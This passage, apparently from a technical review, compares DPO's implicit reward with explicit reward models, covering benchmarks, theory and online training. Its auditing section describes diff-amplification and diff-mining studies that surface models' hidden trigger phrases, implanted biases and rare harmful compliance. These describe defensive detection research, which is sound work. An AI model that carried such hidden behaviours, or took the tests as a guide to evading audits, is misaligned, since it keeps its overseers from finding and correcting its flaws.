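A score so far below 50% means the implicit reward usually ranked the wrong answer higher. The wording of the answers may have contributed. Two of the four rejected answers began with "My", and so did both of the reworded answers that expressed agreement. If the model had learned to make "My" less likely as a first word, its implicit reward for those answers would have been lower. That would still be reliance on surface tokens, but the overlap in wording makes the experiment an unusually severe test.

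The main experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and three random seeds. The researchers trained the models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They checked that the explicit and implicit rewards fitted the training data about equally well. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test answers. Each cell gives the explicit reward's accuracy in per cent, then the implicit reward's.

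| Test set | After training on chat | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 / 64.6 | 48.7 / 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 / 57.9 | 46.7 / 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 / 61.6 | 48.4 / 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 / 61.2 | 48.5 / 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 / 59.3 | 97.1 / 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 / 73.7 | 98.8 / 51.5 |
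| RewardBench, code | 75.4 / 83.0 | 60.4 / 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward scored higher than the implicit reward on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. But paraphrasing lowered the two scores about equally, by 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit reward, and translation into French lowered the explicit reward's score far more. The implicit reward's main problem in these tests was the 10.6-point gap on the original answers. The researchers attribute this gap to wording as well, because new answers to similar prompts differ from the training answers mainly in their words. That is plausible, but relying on this interpretation makes the chat results weaker evidence for their explanation than the controlled experiment is.

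The small training sets may also have widened the gap on familiar data. An implicit reward that relies on particular words should improve as its training covers more of them. Lin and colleagues used far more of UltraFeedback and found a difference of less than 3 points for all three of their models, although the two studies also differ in their models and training settings.

The implicit reward's largest failure was in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit reward was almost perfect on RewardBench's mathematics problems, while the implicit reward was barely better than guessing. Strangely, the implicit reward did better on those same problems, scoring 73.7%, when it was trained on chat instead of mathematical solutions.

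The implicit reward often did better than the explicit reward when tested on a different subject from the one used in training. On code, it led by 8 and 14 points after the two kinds of training, and on mathematics it led by 22 points after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also ruled out two simpler explanations for the overall pattern. The pattern remained when the explicit reward averaged the hidden vectors across the answer, and when the implicit reward had no reference policy. A third kind of reward model, whose score is the probability of "Yes" when the language model is prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, behaved much like the explicit one. So the fragility arises when the score is the probability of the answer itself, not whenever a score is based on token probabilities.

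### Reward-model benchmarks

*RM-Bench* (2024) contains pairs in which one answer has a subtle error, and it varies the length and formatting of both answers so that style doesn't indicate quality. In its comparison, DPO models did better than explicit reward models from the same family trained on the same four datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Explicit reward model | DPO reward | DPO model without the reference policy |
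|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The last column leaves out the reference policy and scores answers by the trained model's log-probability alone. This lowers accuracy by 6 to 14 points, and *RewardBench* (2024) also found a clear drop. Leaving out the reference policy made little difference in the test by Razin and colleagues, probably because they also left it out during training, so the model learned to rank answers without it. A model trained with a reference policy needs the same one for scoring. Many developers release only the final model, which makes its implicit reward hard for anyone else to use.

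More recent results favour explicit models. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether a reward model can identify which of four styles suits a prompt, such as a short formal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same base. When choosing among all four answers, the explicit model was right 39% of the time and the DPO model 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The best explicit model reached 70% on pairs.

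These figures are a weak guide to what DPO can achieve now. Only two of the 24 systems were DPO-trained, and both date from 2024 or earlier. The two Tülu models share a base model, but they may not have trained on the same comparisons. Zhou and Li reworded the prompts but not the answers, so their benchmark doesn't directly test the explanation based on surface tokens.

### Using the DPO reward to label new pairs

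An imperfect judge can still be useful if it doesn't require a separate model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPO-trained model's own implicit reward to create more training data. In each round of the method, called DICE, the current model generates 16 answers to each prompt and scores them by their log-ratios. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new preference pair. The model is then trained on these pairs with DPO, using its version from the start of the round as the reference policy.

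Two additions keep the method from reinforcing its own mistakes. The implicit reward favours long answers, and without a correction the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, set so that the average difference in length is close to zero. They also mix in pairs from the original preference dataset, so that the model doesn't learn only from the implicit reward's judgments, which may be wrong.

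The table compares two rounds of DICE with two rounds of the alternatives. It gives length-adjusted win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and then Arena-Hard.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, already DPO-trained | 12.7 / 10.2 | 18.2 / 22.3 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 / 1.9 | 21.0 / 24.0 |
| Labels from prompting the model as a judge | 14.1 / 13.5 | 21.8 / 28.0 |
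| DICE | 20.7 / 18.5 | 27.6 / 39.1 |

The length penalty accounts for much of the gain. In a one-round test on Zephyr that left out the original pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate was 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it, hardly better than the starting model. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4%. The researchers saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that training can collapse if the initial implicit reward is poor.

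Chen and colleagues also compared the DPO reward with explicit reward models on 500 pairs of answers written by the DPO-trained model. The DPO reward matched GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data and 65.6% for a public reward model trained on 555,000 comparisons. They suggest that an implicit reward has an advantage when scoring its own model's answers, though they note that explicit models trained on plenty of data generally do better across a wider range of tasks.

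Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they used each kind of reward to label new pairs for Gemma-2B. After two rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate was 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the DPO reward, compared with 10.1% before the first round. Their new prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, and they had already found the DPO reward to be weaker on unfamiliar prompts. DICE reuses prompts from the original preference dataset and also corrects for length, so it's unclear from the two experiments which difference matters more.

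*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) nevertheless uses the implicit reward to select training pairs, arguing that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy. The implicit reward is computed from the policy and so changes with it, but this doesn't make its rankings accurate. A developer who plans to use it to label answers to new kinds of prompts would first need to check a sample of the labels against human judgements.

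## Does skipping the reward model produce a worse policy?

Skipping the reward model does not produce a worse policy in the ideal case, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the best fit for each. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting the policy directly then gives the same policy as fitting the reward model and optimising against it.

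The proof is short if we set β to 1 and use an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. Because the two networks can express the same rewards, the best-fitting reward equals log π(y|x) for some policy π, which is the policy that direct training finds. By the argument used for contrastive preference learning, π is also the best policy for the reward log π, so the second stage returns π too. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policy.

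This proof doesn't require good data. If the comparisons are sparse, both routes still have the same set of possible solutions, but some of these may be bad. Both routes reach the policy that is best for the rater only if the comparisons also cover the possible answers and the networks can express the rater's true reward and its optimal policy.

In practice, methods that train a reward model and then generate new answers usually beat methods that train once on a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that show this, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

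### When the policy cannot express the reward

A real network cannot set the probability of every answer separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does when no setting of the network matches the rater's reward. In that case, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences come closest to the real ones. It weights each pair of answers by how often the pair appears in the dataset, so the resulting policy depends on which pairs people compared.

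In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of the first and second answers exceed that of the third by θ and −θ. The true differences are 1 and 2, so θ would have to equal both 1 and −2, which is impossible.

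If almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO fits those and sets θ to about 1. This lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best one. The table gives the exact results for β = 1 and unlimited comparisons.

| Training | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
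| DPO, mostly first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Accurate reward model, then the best θ | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

The two-stage method has the same limited policy, but its second stage fits θ to maximise the penalised reward, while DPO fits θ to best predict the recorded choices. Neither more data nor a better optimiser would help DPO here.

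Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives each comparison two extra adjustable numbers, one per answer. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty stops them from absorbing anything that would change the best policy. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The researchers' theory predicts that AuxDPO matches a two-stage method, but they compared it only with other direct methods, so we don't know whether the prediction holds for language models.

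### When the reward model is the weak part

A reward model can also be too limited to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare learning with and without a reward model in all four combinations of adequate or limited policy class and adequate or limited reward model. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its penalised return under the true reward.

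| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both routes are optimal | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| Policy cannot | Two stages are never worse and sometimes better | Either can win |

DPO can produce a better policy when the reward model is too limited to capture information that the policy could have used. Suppose two answers have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0, but the reward model must score the third answer as the average of the other two. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score, so optimizing the policy against those scores leaves it unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to avoid the third answer.

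It is harder to say which case is typical of language models. Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy or from a smaller one. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. This seems to favour DPO, but Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy must also account for what each token makes possible later. In the two-token example, both openings have a reward of zero, but the policy must learn that opening with A is worth 1.434 and opening with B is worth 1.

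They also argue that this makes DPO need more data. They construct a two-token task with d features, where the first token's reward depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, DPO needs about three times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

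However, the reward model reaches this rate only by searching for the best set of k features, which is rarely feasible. For a practical procedure, the proven error bound is √(k log d/n). This is larger than d/n when n exceeds roughly d², the only range where the limit on DPO applies. The theorem therefore shows that DPO loses the structure of simple rewards, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward-model training benefits from that structure.

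Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on safety data with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model to supply the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, the two-stage method beat online DPO, which trains on new answers from the current policy. When they trained only the reward model's last layers, online DPO did better. These results fit the theory, but the researchers created the weaknesses deliberately, so we can't infer from them which weakness a large modern system has.

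### Answers that the data do not cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) still assume that both methods fit the recorded answers well, and examine what happens on other answers. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and answers. Global coverage means this value is at most C for every possible policy, while local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reference policy.

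DPO's shortfall from the best penalised return is provably at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the global coverage limit and ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on answers from the reference policy. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. A two-stage method has the same kind of bound with the local coverage limit in place of C, and the local limit is never larger and can be much smaller.

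To see how DPO can fail, suppose the reference policy writes each of two equally good answers half the time and never writes a third. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the implicit reward of both answers is too low by 0.1. DPO still predicts people's choices between them perfectly. But the error multiplies each answer's probability by e^(−1), which lowers it from 50% to 18%, so the policy writes the third answer 63% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is therefore infinite. The implicit reward here is nearly right for every answer the data cover, whereas in the earlier counterexample from Xu and colleagues it could be wrong by any amount.

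A reward model avoids this failure only if its scores are bounded, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. If all scores lie between −R and R, the optimised policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. This condition is realistic because engineers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but the protection can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, and a single answer can become up to 485 million times more likely than under the reference.

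Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO, while Gopalan and colleagues say that it isn't. Both are right under their own assumptions. Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward is accurate on covered answers. In the example with one adjustable number, coverage is excellent because the reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third, but the policy with one adjustable number cannot make the implicit reward accurate.

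Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on divergence from the reference policy, measured on new answers from the current policy. HyPO needs no labels for these answers and no reward model. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | Divergence, DPO | Divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
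| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. So new answers help even when they aren't scored. But Song and colleagues note that HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries.

### Why would a second stage help?

A reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and the policy itself generates the new answers. Neither the reward model nor the new answers add information about what people want, and the reward model may lose some. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask why training with a reward model works better than DPO.

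They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a separate reward model, and used the DPO loss in both cases so that any difference in results could not come from the optimiser. The reward model started from the same network as the policy and trained on the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. All other settings stayed the same.

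With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels, and improved it more than a second pass through the original data did.

The researchers then tried to rule out several explanations.

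| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training controls drift from the reference better | Use the same form of penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the training set for online DPO by adding prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train only on the starting model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy |
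| Reward models generalise better to new answers | Compare explicit and implicit rewards as judges | The explicit reward was better, but on familiar data too |

The test of drift isn't decisive, because online DPO applies the penalty to different answers even if the formula is the same. In Song and colleagues' analysis, the choice of answers is what matters. The gap could also arise because the reward model ranks answers more accurately, but as Swamy and colleagues point out, that wouldn't explain why two copies of the same network, trained on the same data, learn to rank answers differently.

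They also doubt that new samples have value in themselves, because with a known reward one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. For a language model, though, that computation would involve every possible answer, so sampling may be valuable for making the search feasible.

### Simple judges and the search for policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often easier than writing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will quickly learn a simple rule for judging, and the second stage then only has to consider policies that are optimal under such rules. DPO has to search among all policies. The researchers prove that DPO would give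 the same result as the two-stage method if its search could be limited to the same policies, provided that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the simple rule.

This explanation agrees with another of their findings. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. It also predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

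- They asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that measures overlap with a summary written by a person. To score a summary, one has to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement.

Both predictions came true, but these results also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the training data cover them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference summary of a new post, so its scores may be too poor to help any method.

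The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues also raises a difficulty. The DPO-trained model judged routes as well as the explicit reward model did, but it never wrote a valid one. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

### Is it the reward or the new samples?

The test with GPT-4o labels comes closest to separating the two. All the training summaries came from the starting model, so online DPO from that model used the same kind of summaries as offline DPO, but with a reward model instead of GPT-4o choosing the winners. The two methods performed about equally, so adding a reward model between the labels and the policy did not help by itself. Performance improved when the reward model judged summaries from a policy already trained with DPO.

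This suggests that the reward model helps mainly by extending the original labels to answers outside the dataset. HyPO gets some benefit from such answers without scoring them, by using them to limit the policy's drift from the reference model. Neither result rules out a separate advantage for explicit rewards on other tasks.

If people or a stronger AI system label the new answers, the policy also receives new information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in this setting. When the data come from a fixed policy, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, and poor coverage makes it larger. If a policy trained on the first batch writes the answers for the next, coverage improves and learning speeds up.

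Even when it trains on new answers, DPO can remain worse than the two-stage method. Shi and colleagues prove this for online DPO when the model cannot represent the optimal policy, despite a sampling scheme designed to help it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also cites earlier findings that relying too heavily on the model's own answers can make training unstable and lower performance.

### DPO against PPO

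Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO mostly favour PPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 compared answers from the two methods on HH-RLHF, and DPO had the lower win rate. Shi and colleagues cite two larger studies from 2024, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Ivison and colleagues on the Tülu 2 models. PPO also performed better in both studies, and both had a good reward signal.

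The main exception Shi and colleagues discuss is the original DPO paper, which reported that DPO beat PPO. They suggest that the paper's reward model, which started from GPT-2-large, was too weak. This explanation fits their theory, but they assigned each study to a case after seeing its result. To choose a method using the theory, a developer would first need to measure whether the policy or the reward model was weaker.

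PPO differs from DPO in having an explicit reward, training on new answers, and using another optimiser, so its lead over DPO doesn't show how much the reward model contributes. The experiments by Swamy and colleagues measure this contribution more cleanly because they keep the optimiser fixed, but they cover only one summarisation task and small models.

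## What does alignment gain and lose when the objective is never represented separately?

A separate reward model can be useful even when it doesn't improve the policy. Developers can examine its scores before training on them, correct it, combine it with other objectives, and use it to check a policy's answers. With a one-stage method such as DPO, they can still compute an implicit reward from the trained policy and its reference policy, but the token scores of this reward depend on the reference policy and, outside text generation, on how the environment behaved during training.

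### Examining a reward model before optimisation

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, show how much developers can learn from a reward model before they optimise against it. They used ten open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

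The search found several biases. On this question, five of the ten models gave common words higher scores even after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, and eight did when the question asked for the worst thing. The models also disagreed considerably, although their developers had trained them for similar purposes.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices by users of a website that asks which of two things they rank higher. The users, who are not a representative sample, ranked "Black people" around 200th among some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful output taught the models to avoid such terms.

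Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty of a public leaderboard, so high benchmark scores had not ruled out these biases. This supports a common reply to critics of one-stage methods, that explicit reward models are opaque too. A separate reward model makes this kind of search possible, but developers still have to run it.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships, such as "love". They trained reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or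 more, and even then reward models built on a third base, Qwen, differed from the others.

DPO's implicit reward doesn't start with such preferences, because every log-ratio is zero before training, but the policy does. If preference training leaves the relative probabilities of "love" and "freedom" unchanged, the two words have equal implicit rewards, but the model still favours whichever one its reference policy favoured. An audit of the log-ratios therefore covers only what training changed. An audit of a two-stage policy's reward model can also miss habits that the policy inherited from its reference policy.

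### Searching an implicit reward

An implicit reward is easier to search in one respect. Running the policy and the reference policy once each gives the log-ratio of every possible next token, whereas an explicit reward model has to score each candidate answer separately.

When the 2025 team searched the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A", although they note that other prompts might have worked better. Comparing with the reference policy matters because subtracting its log-probabilities removes the advantage that common words have in both models.

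The 2026 team asked which reward would turn the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. To answer this, they used log-ratios between the two models, with Gemma 2 as the reference policy.

The raw log-ratios were hard to use because meaningless tokens dominated them. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 20% to 60% has one of only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

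½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is its probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. The word in this example now scores 0.44 and the meaningless token almost nothing.

To test this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. In the comparison between Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

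This comes close to an audit of an implicit reward, but neither model in these pairings was the other's reference policy. The original Gemma does serve as the reference in the authority test, but the training was supervised and used no preferences. The experiments therefore show that researchers can read known differences from log-ratios, but not how well the method finds unintended effects of DPO.

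Log-ratios also measure something different from a reward model's scores. The highest-scoring tokens include fragments such as "Un" and "Har", probably because a token's log-ratio includes the value of everything that could follow it. An explicit reward model scores the token as a finished answer. To do the same with log-ratios, an auditor would have to add the log-ratio of the token that ends the answer.

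Weighting by probability has a drawback for safety work because it hides tokens that both models rarely write. These tokens may belong to bad answers that the implicit reward scores too highly and that further optimisation would make common.

### Amplifying what training changed

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) looks for exactly such rare behaviour. At each token, the method samples from the logits

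z + α(z − z_ref),

where z_ref comes from the model before training and z from the model afterwards. Future Policy Approximation uses the same formula to guess where training is heading.

The formula makes each token's probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]^(1+α), which is the policy we would get by keeping the token's implicit reward and dividing β by 1 + α. Amplification therefore shows roughly what stronger optimisation would produce. The result is only approximate because a smaller β would also change the values of later tokens, which the formula leaves unchanged.

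The table shows how often undesired behaviour appeared in three of Goodfire's tests.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to an unrelated question, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden phrase, written without the trigger that normally produces it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

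The second test comes closest to checking an objective before fully optimising it. By the end of that run, the model complied in 1 of 100 attempts without amplification, so the early warning was correct. But Goodfire tested only small models, and none of the three tests used preference training. The method also makes behaviours look more common than they are, so developers need another way to measure how often they occur.

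In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare logits without generating any text. They run both models over ordinary web pages, list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in the lists. The unknown constants in the logits don't matter here because they don't change the order of the tokens.

The resulting lists helped a GPT-5 agent identify what developers had trained a model on, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the hidden topic. In a model with many implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. A variant that groups tokens by the contexts where they rise also separated two hidden topics, cake baking and computer code, though with a few stray tokens.

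These results are encouraging for audits without a reward model, but most of the tests concern narrow training. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to detect. Preference training usually covers many subjects, so its side effects may be harder to detect. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that existing comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual changes that auditors want to find, and it proposes another form of logit amplification to address this.

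### Correcting the objective and training again

Developers who find a flaw in a reward model can fix the labels and refit it, or adjust its scores directly, before training a policy. With DPO, they discover such a flaw only after training a policy, and then have to correct the data and train again. The extra computation may be modest, because DPO doesn't generate text during training.

The implicit reward can help find bad labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracks it while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model is trained with DPO on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Late in training, the chosen answer's implicit reward was on average 0.72 higher than the rejected answer's for clean pairs, but 0.22 lower for pairs that a separate check had confirmed as mislabelled. The model still favoured the better answer in those pairs, even though the loss pushed it towards the wrong label. An explicit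 reward model might reveal bad labels in the same way, so this is not necessarily an advantage of DPO.

Developers can also correct an implicit reward without changing the original labels, as DICE did with its length penalty. This is good evidence that people can edit and reuse an implicit reward, but the correction brought back a second stage of generating new answers and training again.

### Reusing the scores after a rule changes

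One could argue that nothing is lost without a separate objective, because the log-ratio can always be recovered and reused. The two-token example shows what this requires.

Suppose a developer forbids the answer AA, so the software forces both the policy and the reference policy to write B after an opening A. The old policy still opens with A 61% of the time, producing AB, which earns nothing. It earns 1 only when it opens with B, so its average reward is 0.393. If we optimise the original reward again, the openings A and B are worth 0 and 1. The best policy opens with B with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731, so its average reward is also 0.731.

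The log-ratios are enough to find this new policy. Their sums over complete answers are −1.240 for AB and −0.240 for BA and BB. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, so optimising the sums leads to the same policy.

But the totals matter, and the separate token scores are misleading. The opening A still scores 0.194, compared with −0.240 for B, because the old policy was likely to continue to AA. The problem shows up only in the second token's score of −1.434. Training has to carry that low score back to the first token, which is the reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to avoid.

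A developer can enforce a simple ban more easily by letting the old policy finish its answer, discarding it if it is AA, and sampling again. The remaining answers start with B 84% of the time, which is exactly optimal if the penalty is still measured against the unrestricted reference policy. This takes about two attempts per answer here, but it becomes impractical when the policy almost always breaks the new rule.

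### When the environment changes

The totals survive the ban on AA because of how the values enter each token's score. In text generation, by the soft Bellman equation, the score equals

r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Banning some tokens makes the old values wrong, but they still cancel when we add up the scores along an answer. Each remaining token leads to the same text as before, so the value added at one token is subtracted at the next.

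When transitions are random, the score instead contains the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the old environment. If those probabilities change, the values no longer cancel, even on average.

For example, a model can answer a question from memory, which earns 1.5, or run the web search described earlier, which is equally likely to find a helpful page worth 3 or a useless one worth 1. We assume each page allows only one answer, so there are no further choices to score, and searching is worth 2 on average. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each option half the time, the optimal log-ratios are 0.219 for searching and −0.281 for answering from memory.

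Now the search engine gets worse and finds the helpful page only 10% of the time. Searching is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so the model should answer from memory. Yet the log-ratio is still 0.5 higher for searching. Further training against the log-ratios would not correct this, however often the model tried the new search engine, because they don't depend on which page it finds. A separate reward model that scores the final answers would still give 3, 1 and 1.5, and training against it in the new environment would push the model towards answering from memory.

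The same failure can occur without randomness if an action starts leading to a different state, because its score still includes the value of the old state.

Inverse preference learning keeps more information, because it has a Q-function and a value function as well as a policy. Hejna and Sadigh compute the reward as Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], but this works only with the transition probabilities for which Q was trained. In the example, without discounting, the old probabilities give searching a reward of 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The new ones give 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and this error makes searching still appear to be worth 2. A developer who wants to use the reward in a new environment therefore has to recover it first with data from the old one. A policy trained by contrastive preference learning doesn't include the values needed for this calculation.

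It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The robot experiments with both methods tested policies in the environments that produced their training data, so they don't measure how well the learned objective transfers.

### Borrowing scores from a smaller model

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning are the methods, mentioned earlier, that steer a large model with a small tuned model's token scores. They need no further training, and they choose each token with probability proportional to

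π_large(a|s) [π_small(a|s)/π_small,ref(a|s)]^w,

where π_small,ref is the small model before training and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues link the two methods to work that guides text generation with a separately trained value function.

The transfer is approximate because the small model's scores depend on its own reference policy. In the two-token example, suppose a larger model opens with A or B equally often but follows an opening A with another A only 10% of the time. An opening A is now less promising, because reaching AA requires moving further from this model's original probabilities. The optimal policy for the larger model opens with A 38% of the time. Using the small model's token scores with w = 1 makes the larger model open with A 61% of the time, as the small model did.

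The mistake does little harm in this case. The borrowed scores raise the larger model's average reward from 0.60 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the optimal policy. The gap could be larger for long answers, where the two models have more chances to differ. Every answer also takes more compute, because three models must run at once.

If we instead multiply the larger model's probability of each complete answer by exp(the answer's total score / β) and normalize, we get the optimal policy exactly. But normalizing requires summing over every possible answer, which DPO's derivation avoids.

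### Combining several objectives

Explicit rewards are easy to combine. A developer can choose weights for a helpfulness score and a safety score, add the weighted scores, and train a policy on the sum. To try different weights, the developer repeats only the policy training.

Adding the log-ratios of two DPO models can go wrong if we apply the sum one token at a time. Take the original two-token reward and a second reward that is the same except that AA earns 0 and AB earns 2. Under the sum of these rewards, all four answers earn 2, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. But the optimal policy for each separate reward opens with A 61% of the time, because it can then favour the second token that earns 2 under that reward. Adding the two policies' token scores makes the combined policy open with A 70% of the time, although no second token earns 2 under both rewards. Adding scores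 for complete answers avoids this problem, because the two models' log-ratio totals add up to −0.480 for every answer.

One-stage methods can also combine objectives during training, as PreSa does with preferences and safety labels. But training fixes the balance between the two objectives, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the policy.

### Judging answers and measuring uncertainty

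Choosing the best of several sampled answers is the easiest of these uses to keep. The log-ratio can score the answers, although it is often less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data. Computing it requires running both the trained model and its reference, whereas an explicit reward model is a single network that can be much smaller than the policy.

When a DPO model scores its own answers, an error that makes it write a bad answer may also make it score that answer highly, because the same network does both. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons can share some of these errors, but not necessarily all of them.

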